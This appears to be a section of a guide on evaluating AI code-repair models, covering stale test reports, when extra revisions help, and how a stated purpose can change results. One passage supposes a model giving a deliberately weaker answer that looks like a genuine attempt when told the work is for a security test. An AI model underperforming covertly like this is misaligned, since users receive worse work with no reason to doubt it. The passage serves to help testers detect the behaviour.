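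One task used a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The correct shift was 4, and the outdated report came from a version that used 12. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The 14B model didn't make that mistake, though it broke more programs overall. Both models are old and small, so the study can't show how often a current system would be misled by an outdated report.

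The same experiment helps with a more general question, which is whether to ask for another revision at all. Let a be the chance that a revision repairs a faulty program, and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. If the program is already correct with probability q, one more revision changes that probability by

(1 − q)a − qb

This is positive only when q is below a / (a + b). With a current test report, Qwen2.5-14B repaired 120 of 135 faulty programs and broke 4 of 135 correct ones, so another revision was worthwhile only if the program was less than about 97% likely to be correct already. With the neutral text, it repaired 119 and broke 17, which lowered the threshold to about 87%.

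Repeated revision can therefore make programs worse. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-7B to revise each program three times, giving it a current report each time. 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, but only 67.3% were correct after the second. By the end, the model had produced a correct program and then broken it in 16% of the runs.

One safeguard is to label every report with the version of the code it describes and to keep the last version that passed its tests. When this was tried with the 7B model, the number of correct programs that ended up broken fell from 13 to 0 out of 135, although the evidence is thin because all 13 came from three tasks. The number of faulty programs repaired also fell, from 100 to 93.

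### What the user says the work is for

A wrong diagnosis or an old report gives the model false information about the code. Telling the model what the work is for usually doesn't change the correct answer, but the model might still do worse work for one purpose than for another.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 faulty programs twice, first saying that each program is for a shop's website and then that it is for testing a security system. The code, task and unit tests stay the same. If the model repairs 90 programs for the shop and 75 for the security test, and repeated runs show a similar gap, the stated purpose has probably affected the repairs.

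The tester should then read the failed answers. The model may have openly refused some of the security requests, in which case the user at least knows to look for help elsewhere. An answer that looks like a genuine attempt but falls short of the model's usual work does more harm, because the user has no reason to doubt it. Both count as failures in a pass rate, so the tester should count refusals separately.

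If the scenarios for one sub-task mention a shop and those for another mention a security test, the difference in purpose may also account for some of the difference in scores. The simplest solution is to use the same purpose for every sub-task, then test the effect of purpose separately by changing only the sentence that states it.

### Working out why two results differ

Suppose a model explains the `TypeError` correctly in 90 of 100 programs with a missing price, but finds out why the price is missing in only 70. Before concluding that the model is worse at null-pointer debugging, the tester should look for other explanations:

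| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Run both requests several times and see whether the same programs fail |
| Uneven difficulty | Vary the difficulty within each sub-task, and give both sub-tasks to a second model |
| The judging rule | Grade the same answers again under a second rule |
| The surrounding information | Remove it, or replace it with neutral text of the same length |

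If different programs fail in every run, the model is unreliable on the whole group, and a user may get a correct answer by asking again. If the same 30 fail each time, the tester can look for what they have in common. For example, if the lookup that returned `None` is in another function in all 30, the tester can move it into `total` and ask again. If the model then finds the cause, it can debug a missing price but has trouble tracing one across functions.

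Reading the answers may show that the gap between sub-tasks comes from the grading rule. A model might say that "the catalogue has no price for one of the items" without mentioning that the order contains "rcie". This answer fails under a strict rubric but passes under a lenient one. If the score rises from 70 to 88 under the lenient rubric, most of the gap came from how much detail the grader required. The strict score may still be the right one for a beginner, who might respond to the vaguer answer by adding "rcie" to the catalogue.
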